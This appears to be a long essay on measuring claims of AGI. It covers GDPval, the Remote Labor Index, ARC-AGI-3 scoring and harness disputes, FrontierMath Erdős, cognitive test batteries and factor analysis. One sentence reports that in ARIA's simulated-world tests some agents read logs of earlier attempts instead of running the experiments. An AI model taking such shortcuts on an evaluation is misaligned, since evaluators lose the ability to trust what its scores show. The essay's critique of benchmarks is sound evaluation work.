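The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. Language models are best at working with text and tables, while many of the freelance projects require the system to watch a video or listen to a recording and notice what is wrong with it. Common failures included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish quality.

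Whole projects also leave less room for error, because mistakes accumulate over a long task. A system that gets each file right 70% of the time would complete only about 3% of ten-file projects if its errors were independent. An expert comparing two reports may still prefer the one with a small mistake, but a client won't accept an animation that stops halfway. METR's time horizon measures the effect of task length more directly.

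These Remote Labor Index scores are for systems from the autumn of 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% score doesn't indicate how well GPT-6 Astra would do. A developer would have to run the projects again with Astra, and should compare the result with Astra's GDPval score.

### How the work tests bear on OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. GDPval provides good evidence about outperforming people, because experts compare the system's work directly with a person's and the tasks come from many occupations. It provides little evidence of autonomy, because somebody has already chosen the task, collected the files and written the instructions. In most jobs, a large part of the work is finding out what needs doing, consulting colleagues and revising a draft after a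 client complains.

The Remote Labor Index requires more autonomy within each project, but its projects come from freelance websites, which carry only a small and unusual part of the economy's work, and it leaves out those that depend on talking to the client. A high score would show that a system can finish substantial jobs alone. A low score would be strong evidence against the claim for the kinds of work the index covers, but much weaker evidence against it for accounting or law.

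Ng's test would cover autonomy best, because the system has to learn the job, deal with other people and keep working for days. How much the test shows about "most" work would depend entirely on how the judges chose the jobs. They could choose jobs at random, with each occupation's chance of selection proportional to the wages it pays.

None of the three tests includes physical work. *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home and paid 46% of all wages. By those figures, a system that beat people at every remote job would still fall slightly short of beating them at most economically valuable work, measured by wages. OpenAI could reply that such a system would also take over the office tasks within other jobs, or that the Charter is about cognitive work. The Charter's wording doesn't settle this, so a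 developer that uses its definition has to decide before testing whether nursing and construction count.

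## Giving the system tasks it has never met

The jobs in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index belong to occupations that people have practised and written about for years, so a system could do many of these jobs largely by recalling how others did similar work. To find out how the system copes with something unfamiliar, an examiner has to give it a task that is new.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argues that skill is a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself, because a developer can produce almost any amount of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding practice. He therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test situations differ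 from the practice.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game and both win 60% of their games against the same opponent, but one needed 20 practice games and the other two million. They are equally skilled at the game, but the first learned far more efficiently, provided it hadn't already mastered a similar one. That condition is hard to check in a language model trained on much of what people have written. Chollet addresses this by using tasks that require only basic knowledge nearly everyone has, such as the fact that objects continue to exist when hidden.

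François Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and people take about 30 seconds to solve each one. Language models did badly on the benchmark for five years, until reasoning models arrived.

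By then the format was no longer new. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions with a program, and train it on the correct ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. In a test on the benchmark's second version, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta. The benchmark uses those same colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't name the benchmark.

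### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The public can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private as a held-out test, so that developers can't train a system on them. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

On each turn, the system receives a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, written out as text. It replies with one action, which may be a press of one of five keys, an undo command or a click on a cell. Nothing moves until it replies, so fast reactions don't help. The instructions say only that this is a game and the goal is to win. The pictures contain no letters, numerals or recognisable objects such as door keys, and colours don't have their usual meanings, such as green for "go".

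For example, the first level might show a blue square in a maze, an L-shape in one corner, a white cross, and a box containing an upside-down L.

1. The system presses each of the five keys once. Four of them move the square and the fifth does nothing.
2. It moves the square to the box in seven actions, but the square can't get in.
3. It tries the cross, five actions away. When the square lands there, the L in the corner makes a quarter turn.
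4. Another quarter turn would make the L match the one in the box, so the system guesses that matching them is the goal. It steps off the cross and back on, which takes two actions.
5. It returns to the box in six actions. The square enters, and the level ends.

The system has used 25 actions. It had to explore, work out what the cross does, choose a goal for itself and plan a route. These are the four abilities ARC Prize wants to test. Later levels combine the first rules with new ones.

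Guessing rarely works. The designers generally rejected a level if random play would win it more than once in 10,000 attempts. They were less strict about first levels, which serve as tutorials. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

### From actions to a score

ARC Prize compares the system's actions with those of people who were also playing the game for the first time:

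level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

The human figure is the median for those who finished the level. If it is 20 in the invented level, the system scores (20/25)², or 64%. (The printed formula can also be read as applying the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper gives 115% as the maximum.)

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is a possible result for the whole game:

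| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 30 | 24 | 115% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.94, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 46%. A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here, so a system can't make up for an unfinished level by being very quick on the others. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

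Because the scoring squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, a system that took three times as many actions as people to finish every level would score only 11%. ARC Prize stops an attempt at a level after five times as many actions as people took, when finishing it could earn at most 4% for that level. A system can therefore score near zero even if it learned something.

### Scores from March to September

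At the launch in March 2026, the best system was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize had measured 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. All these scores come from 55 of the private games.

Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% from July for a system called Tycho. The best official score at the time was about 30%. ARC Prize has also released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players.

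### What each harness lets the system remember

With the Standard harness, the model can carry notes forward through a game but loses any reasoning it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had turned on both features for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, when its score on the public games almost tripled.

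The two headline figures for Astra also come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to 60 at medium:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did about equally well at every effort setting shown when its reasoning was preserved. When its reasoning was not preserved, more effort helped a great deal, perhaps because the model could partly reconstruct the lost reasoning.

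OpenAI sees the missing memory as a fault in the test, because it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and its products preserve that reasoning. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

Others see the adapter as an unfair advantage. The Decoder, a technology news site, replied to OpenAI in July that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test the model alone, so the official harness leaves out provider-specific settings. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use.

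The critics are right that 99.9% is the wrong figure for comparing Astra with another developer's model, unless that model also had its own memory features. ARC Prize largely dealt with this problem by deciding to publish both kinds of score. The adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people used their own memories and the adapter contains no hints about the games. The tailored harness that helped Opus 4.6 on one game was different because its designers had built in strategies. But outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check what Astra carried from one move to the next.

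Memory may not have been the only obstacle for the earlier models. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games from pictures into text descriptions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games at launch, needed a median of 24 steps per level in the text versions, compared with 23 for people. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the conversions weren't exact because some of the puzzles are spatial. Even so, the result suggests that part of the difficulty was reading a grid of 4,096 cells. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper rules out this explanation because Opus 4.6 could win a game in the same format with the right harness. But that harness let the model analyse the pictures with its own programs, which could have helped it read them.

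### What "humans solve 100%" means

About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them had finished. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this selection rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports people's results on the public games. All 10 people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the game people found hardest. Across all the public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% under the official formula.

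momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on an internet forum, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. That is too harsh as a description of the games, since a test of human abilities should leave out tasks that people can't do. It is a fair criticism of the slogan, which compares the combined successes of a group with the average score of one system. A comparison with the average tester's 48% would still have shown a very large gap in March.

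The 48% may understate what people can do. Players earned about $130 for a session and only $5 more for each game they finished. They had 20 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, so many players probably gave up early.

Astra's efficiency is more impressive than you would think from its score alone. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and Live Science reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, and the typical participant didn't finish most games.

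However, these figures count only moves made in the game, not the many possible moves Astra can consider before making one. Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It cost $18,817 to run on 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human players attempted about nine games in a session, so each attempt cost roughly $15. Measured by cost, Astra was over twenty times less efficient than people, though computing prices may fall.

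### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and short puzzle games are a small part of that. ARC Prize said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra reached 99.9%. The games have a narrow format. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal and a definite end. Real work often involves chance, other people and goals that change halfway through.

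Aguilera Briones makes a related objection to Chollet's whole approach, that a benchmark of this kind may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Astra's result can't settle this. An examiner would have to test whether systems that do well on the games also learn other new things quickly, such as an unfamiliar board game with dice and opponents, or the procedures of an invented office.

The score also leaves out part of Chollet's definition, because it counts a system's experience within a game but not its experience in training. A system trained on a million invented games might need very few moves in the next one, and Chollet would attribute that skill to the training rather than to intelligence. Because the private games differ from the public ones, they make it harder to raise a score this way, but they can't rule it out. Unless OpenAI discloses what Astra was trained on, outsiders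 can't tell how new the games were to it.

An examiner can reduce this doubt by inventing games of a different kind and trying them on ten people first. ARC Prize has a useful check on whether two games differ. They are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Failure in unfamiliar games would be informative if the system has a working memory and the people in the baseline group succeed. A system that consistently needs ten times as many moves as those people does not learn as efficiently as humans, regardless of what work it can do.

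### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis said a system that did this would be AGI. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose building such tests from known scientific breakthroughs in general.

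General relativity is a good choice because a system could hardly reach it by finding patterns in measurements. Zahavy (2026) points out in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had very little observational data, so he had to think of a new explanation first and then derive its consequences. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack a mechanism for that first step, and the test would check that claim.

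One practical problem for a serious attempt is the shortage of old text. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on dated historical documents. The earliest model's training data stops at 1913 and contains about 80 billion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, nearly 200 times as many. The Zurich group built its models for historical research, and a model trained on so little text would probably fail Hassabis's test simply because it had too little material to learn physics and mathematics from.

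Later knowledge can also get into the test. A library may date a book to 1905 even though the scan includes an introduction from 1960. Training a model to answer questions usually requires examples written by people who grew up after relativity was known. The question itself can also give away too much of the answer, for instance by asking for a theory in which matter curves space.

A system trained on material up to 1911 could start from Einstein's first steps toward general relativity. By then he had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, and had calculated that the Sun should bend starlight.

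Marking the answer would be difficult as well, because more than one theory can fit the same evidence. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives an example from the history of special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory. When an 1887 experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through it become shorter. This explained the result without giving up the ether. An examiner who looked only for Einstein's theory could fail a system for proposing a reasonable alternative.

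If a system is asked to derive general relativity, it would be fairer to mark its theory's predictions. General relativity explains a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since the nineteenth century. It also predicts that the Sun bends starlight by twice the amount Einstein calculated in a 1911 paper, so a system that derived the larger figure could not have copied it from that paper.

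A pass would be very strong evidence of scientific originality if the examiner could rule out leaks. Nearly all ordinary adults would fail, so a system's failure would provide almost no evidence about whether it matches them.

Invented worlds avoid the problem of historical leaks. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has tested whether AI agents can discover the rules of hidden simulated worlds by experiment. Nobody could have written about these rules before, but when logs from earlier attempts were visible, some agents tried to learn the rules by reading the logs instead of doing the experiments.

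### FrontierMath Erdős

Unsolved problems have no known answer that the system could have already seen. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and AI companies have announced solutions to several. These announcements are hard to interpret because companies seldom say how many other problems the system tried, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested systems under controlled conditions on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked the conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each system got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without internet access or human help, but had a library of 476,000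 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

The system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. This makes the marking very reliable, but the score can be too low for a system that finds a correct argument and then fails to translate it into Lean.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A difference of two problems could easily be luck, but Adamczewski and Bloom also had Astra repeat many of the problems. It solved one of the two in all six attempts and the other in all four attempts.

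In these extra attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One concerned sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two different selections of numbers have the same total. Erdős, who began working on such sets in 1931, conjectured that the largest number in a set of *n* whole numbers of this kind must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the example, the largest number is 8, which is half of 2⁴. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that in large enough sets, the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test.

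Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. They were not produced under the benchmark's rules, so they can't be compared with Astra's two.

We can learn a lot about AI in mathematics from even one success. Specialists had failed to solve the problem, and the program has checked the proof. Astra can't have memorised the solution, because none existed, but it may have combined known methods in a way that mathematicians had overlooked. Bloom expects experts to need time to decide how much in the proofs is really new.

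Such a success is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because a specialised system might achieve it too. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier agent, designed to search for formal proofs, that settled nine of 353 statements taken from Erdős's problems. Those statements were less carefully chosen and probably easier, but the result shows that a system can solve an open problem without also being able to plan a dinner or learn a new job. Mathematics also suits AI training unusually well, since a program can check millions of attempted proofs, so we would expect it to be among the strongest abilities of a system with a jagged profile.

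Solving more problems from the same list would add less evidence of general intelligence than one might expect from the number solved, because the problems come mostly from number theory and combinatorics, and seven of them concern a single kind of set. They also test only whether a system can answer other people's questions, and finding questions worth asking is a large part of research.

Astra's failures on the other problems don't count against general intelligence either, since no mathematician had solved them. If a developer's claim is about ordinary adults, comparing the system with ten people learning a new game is more useful than testing it on 68 problems that experts had failed to solve.

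## Measuring breadth with batteries of cognitive tests

A claim that a system is general covers its whole range of abilities, so a few successes can't establish it. A system that learns new games quickly and disproves an old conjecture may still forget a user's name overnight. Suppose a system is strong in six areas and weak in four. An examiner who tests three areas at random has a one in six chance of finding no weakness, and a developer who picks the three areas can avoid the weak ones.

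A test battery covers every area on a list, so nobody can leave out the ones where a system does poorly. The result still depends on who wrote the list and how the examiner combines the scores.

### The battery in *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten areas from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests for people follow. Each area is worth 10 points, split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for working out a rule from examples, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback.

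In one working-memory item, the system has to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse the order. Another item tests whether the system invents facts when asked which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign. Napoleon never fought in South Africa, so the question has a false premise, like the one about Norway leaving the European Union.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
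|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Twelve of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from tasks with images or sound, which the version of GPT-4 in the table couldn't process. Much of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model got any points for storing new memories, such as an address the user mentioned earlier that day or a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

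As of August 2026, the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-6 Astra had no official score. Anyone could calculate an unofficial one, because the framework is a collection of task descriptions and people can mark the answers by hand, but two markers might reach different totals.

A full score requires mastery of everything in the battery, including calculus, musical judgement and a competition problem about geometric sequences. Many university graduates would lose points on these, so GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean that it was 57% of the way to an ordinary educated adult. Without scores from a sample of people, nobody knows what total a typical graduate would get.

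### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues designed their framework around that comparison with people. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting a first impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several basic faculties at once. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it. The Hendrycks battery, by contrast, has no separate area for attention or metacognition.

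In this procedure, evaluators test the system on a wide range of tasks, give the same tasks to the sample of adults with an upper secondary education, and then work out the system's percentile in each faculty.

The tasks have to meet five requirements:

- Each task targets a particular ability, so that a failure shows what is missing.
- The test items stay private.
- An independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
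- The difficulty ranges from things people find easy to the limits of human ability.
- The formats vary, because a system may simply be good at multiple-choice questions.

The paper's three example profiles (below the human median in at least one of ten faculties, above it in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten) can be hard to tell apart. If a system scores at the 53rd percentile for attention, with a margin of error of six points, it could fit the first profile or the second.

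Burnell and colleagues name three sources of this uncertainty. The tasks may be badly worded or too similar to each other. They may measure something other than the intended faculty; for example, a memory test hidden in a long story also tests reading. The system's results also vary from run to run.

The profiles in the paper are hypothetical because good tests for several faculties don't exist yet. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a public competition to create some on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It offered $200,000 in prizes and covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by an entrant in the executive-functions section, explains that the contest was needed because ordinary benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so you can't tell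 from a high score which one the model used.

One of the four grand prizes went to a test called GAUGE, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), an announcement by the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE checks whether a model that reports being unsure also acts unsure, for instance by declining to answer. The winners tried it on eight models with questions from mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The announcement gives no scores and mentions no human baseline. GAUGE could fill part of the gap in metacognition, but a full battery would need many such tests, each with a human baseline.

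### Combining the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues combine their battery's ten scores into one by taking the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, allows much less of this, and a single score of zero makes the whole result zero.

| Scores in ten areas | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
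|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Nine at 100, one at 1 | 90.1 | 63 |
| Nine at 100, one at 30 | 93 | 89 |
| All ten at 60 | 60 | 60 |

The system in the first row is far more general than the one in the last row by the arithmetic mean, but not general at all by the geometric mean. The second row shows a problem with the geometric mean, which jumps from 0 to 63 when the weakest score rises from 0% to 1%, even though few tests have enough questions to distinguish those two scores.

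Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system needs sufficient ability in every essential area and that an average can hide a critical weakness. Because any single way of averaging is open to dispute, he uses a whole family of them:

*M*ₚ = (average of all *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *s* is the score in an area, and *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. (He starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.)

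These figures depend on the arbitrary number that Fourati substitutes for zero scores. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean 0. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with a millionth of the full score. If he had used a billionth, the geometric mean would have been 8%. He also calculates that raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 would increase its arithmetic mean by only 3 points but its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

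Fourati supports his measure by noting that the 24% it gives GPT-5 is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to the model's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is weak support because percentages from unrelated tests have no common scale. If ARC Prize had chosen easier puzzles, the arithmetic mean might have looked like the better measure.

Human cases also make it doubtful that every area is essential. A deaf person who got no points for auditory processing would have a geometric mean of 0, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

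Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, would give more weight to abilities that others depend on. In his view, general intelligence is a cluster of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together, such as the ability to recover from mistakes. He points out that weighting all abilities equally amounts to a strong claim that speed matters as much as reasoning, so it isn't a neutral choice. His example weights, which draw on studies of human intelligence, are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for storing and retrieving memories, and 6% for speed.

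Reynolds mainly objects to equal weights because they let a system with no lasting memory look fairly general. But applying his own weights to the scores in the table raises GPT-5 from 57% to 64%, because they give less weight to memory storage and more to the subjects GPT-5 is best at. He says the weights are only illustrative. Part of the problem is that they come from human studies, which compare people with somewhat better and somewhat worse memories and can't show how much a mind loses when it stores nothing at all.

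In 1953, surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. His measured IQ afterwards was above average, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. A similar memory gap in an AI system may be tolerable if AGI means reasoning as well as an adult, but it disqualifies the system if AGI means holding down a job without supervision.

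Reynolds also proposes testing lasting memory separately. The examiner teaches the system something new, tests it immediately, and tests it again one, three and seven days later in fresh sessions. If it gets 80% right at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, it has kept 75%, 50% and 25% of what it learned, an average of 50%. Unlike a single weighted total, this average would clearly show the weakness in lasting memory.

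An examiner can avoid much of the argument about averages by publishing all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and by setting a minimum for each area before testing.

### Whether AI scores have a common factor

If AI systems' scores on different tests were correlated as people's are, an examiner could test a system in a few areas and infer its ability in the rest, as an employer does with an exam.

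Researchers study this with factor analysis. They take the scores of many models on many tests and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. Then they look for hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. When there is only one factor, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in the test's scores that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.81 means the factor explains about 66%.

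Studies of language models have repeatedly found one dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores, with an average loading of 0.81. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. In people, the general factor usually explains about 40 to 50% of the variation in scores on a battery of diverse tests.

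The larger share for AI may only reflect differences in the size and age of the models. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Something similar can happen with AI models, as in these invented results:

| Year | Model | Translation score | Chess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | 30 | 40 |
| 2023 | B | 40 | 30 |
| 2024 | C | 50 | 60 |
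| 2024 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 2025 | E | 70 | 80 |
| 2025 | F | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, the correlation between translation and chess is 0.83, close to the average of 0.82 that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found between real benchmarks. But within each year, the model that translates better plays chess worse. The correlation is strong only because developers improved both skills every year.

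Real models also differ greatly in scale and date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models in which the most important factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). On Epoch AI's scale, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A record can only rise, but the size of this increase shows how much the best score can change in ten months.

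This explanation also fits an odd result in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, so most models with scores on both tests are probably recent and about equally good at simple programming. Among models of similar age and strength, the correlation may largely disappear.

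To find out whether AI has anything like the human general factor, researchers would need to compare models of the same size and date trained on different material. If the models that were better at translation were also better at chess, size and date couldn't explain the correlation.

Even a genuine common factor would leave out any ability that all the models lack. If every model scores zero for memory storage, the scores don't vary, so factor analysis can't detect the gap. A common factor can also reflect the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its single factor partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, and proposes more basic cognitive tasks to complement them.

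High correlations between benchmark scores also weaken the evidence from passing many benchmarks. Few people would call the models in these studies generally intelligent, so the correlations show that a narrow system that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on the others. An examiner therefore can't treat ten such benchmarks as independent tests and multiply their likelihood ratios. Tests of hearing, lasting memory and social judgement would add more evidence than another set of exam questions.

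### Objections to the batteries

Some test items may not measure what they are supposed to. In an online discussion of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, a commenter gave DeepSeek several of the paper's questions about films and pictures without the films or pictures. The model answered one correctly in two of three attempts and also identified Satan as the subject of a picture, apparently from the wording of the question. It got others wrong, including one where it answered all three times that an animal was a cat. The commenter also estimated that around 30% of the problems came from sample tests that the College Board, an American exam organisation, had published about ten years earlier. A model has probably seen those tests in training.

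Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They advise examiners to reword questions or write similar ones, and say that a system can solve all their examples without having mastered the ability being tested. An examiner can check the picture questions by asking each one with and without its picture. If a system gets 70% right with the pictures and 40% without them, the pictures helped with at most half of the 60% it got wrong without them. This control takes little effort, and without it examiners may credit a model with visual ability it doesn't have.

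A more basic objection is that categories derived from people may not suit machines. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that a general factor in language models would come from things like patterns in the training data and how models split text into tokens, and would have nothing in common with the human one. The paper presents this as a theorem but only lists the supposed causes. It also emphasizes that eight models all got full marks on a 50-question knowledge test, which it calculates would be almost impossible by chance. That rules out guessing, but it doesn't show that human categories are useless for machines, because the questions may just have been too easy.

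Burnell and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the general objection. They use faculties to describe what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and they accept that machines may have abilities people lack. If people can remember a name for a week and a system can't, the failure matters to an employer whatever its cause.

The objection still has some force, because psychologists identified human abilities by studying how people differ. An ability that every healthy adult has, such as knowing that yesterday's conversation took place, doesn't show up in those differences and is easy to overlook. A battery designed for humans could therefore miss failures that nobody expects from a person. Everyday tasks that past systems failed, such as noticing a missing page, are a useful addition to any list of faculties.

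The last objection is that software can fill some of the gaps. A harness can save notes after every session and show the relevant ones to the model later, so the model may score points for memory storage even though its weights haven't changed. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They expect very long prompts, the most common substitute for memory, to fail when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated information.

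Reynolds suggests a way to tell whether a tool extends an ability or replaces a missing one. The examiner tests the system with the tool intact, then damaged (for example, with 30% of its stored entries corrupted), then removed. A system whose score goes from 80% to 70% to 65% has an ability of its own that the tool improves, whereas one that falls from 80% to 45% to 20% relied on the tool for most of its score.

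That test evaluates only the model, whereas Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its notes. The example test plan calls for clearing the notes before each task, so a developer who wants the notes to count has to change that entry before the battery begins.

The examiner can then test whether the notes work as a memory. On Monday, the examiner teaches the system and a group of new employees how to process refunds. On Wednesday, the rule for foreign customers changes. Two weeks of unrelated work later, a foreign customer asks for a refund, and nobody mentions the rule. If the system applies the new rule as often as the employees do, whether it stored the rule in its weights or its notes makes little practical difference for this kind of work.

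## Telling robust capability from lucky performance

A system that handles the foreign customer's refund correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow, even with the same notes and the same request. Because a model's output is partly random, an examiner can't tell from one success whether to expect another.

People use "luck" to mean several things. A system may guess an answer that it can't work out. It may have a real but unsteady ability and be tested during a good run. Or it may do well only because the wording of the question suits it. Repeating the task exposes an unsteady ability but not a dependence on wording, since a system may always succeed with one version of a question and always fail with another.

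### What a single success can prove

An examiner can easily rule out guessing by choosing tasks with many possible answers. A system that picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time, but if the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, a random guess is right only one time in 1,000. However, a developer who lets the system guess 1,000 times and publishes only the best result has a 63% chance of showing a correct answer.

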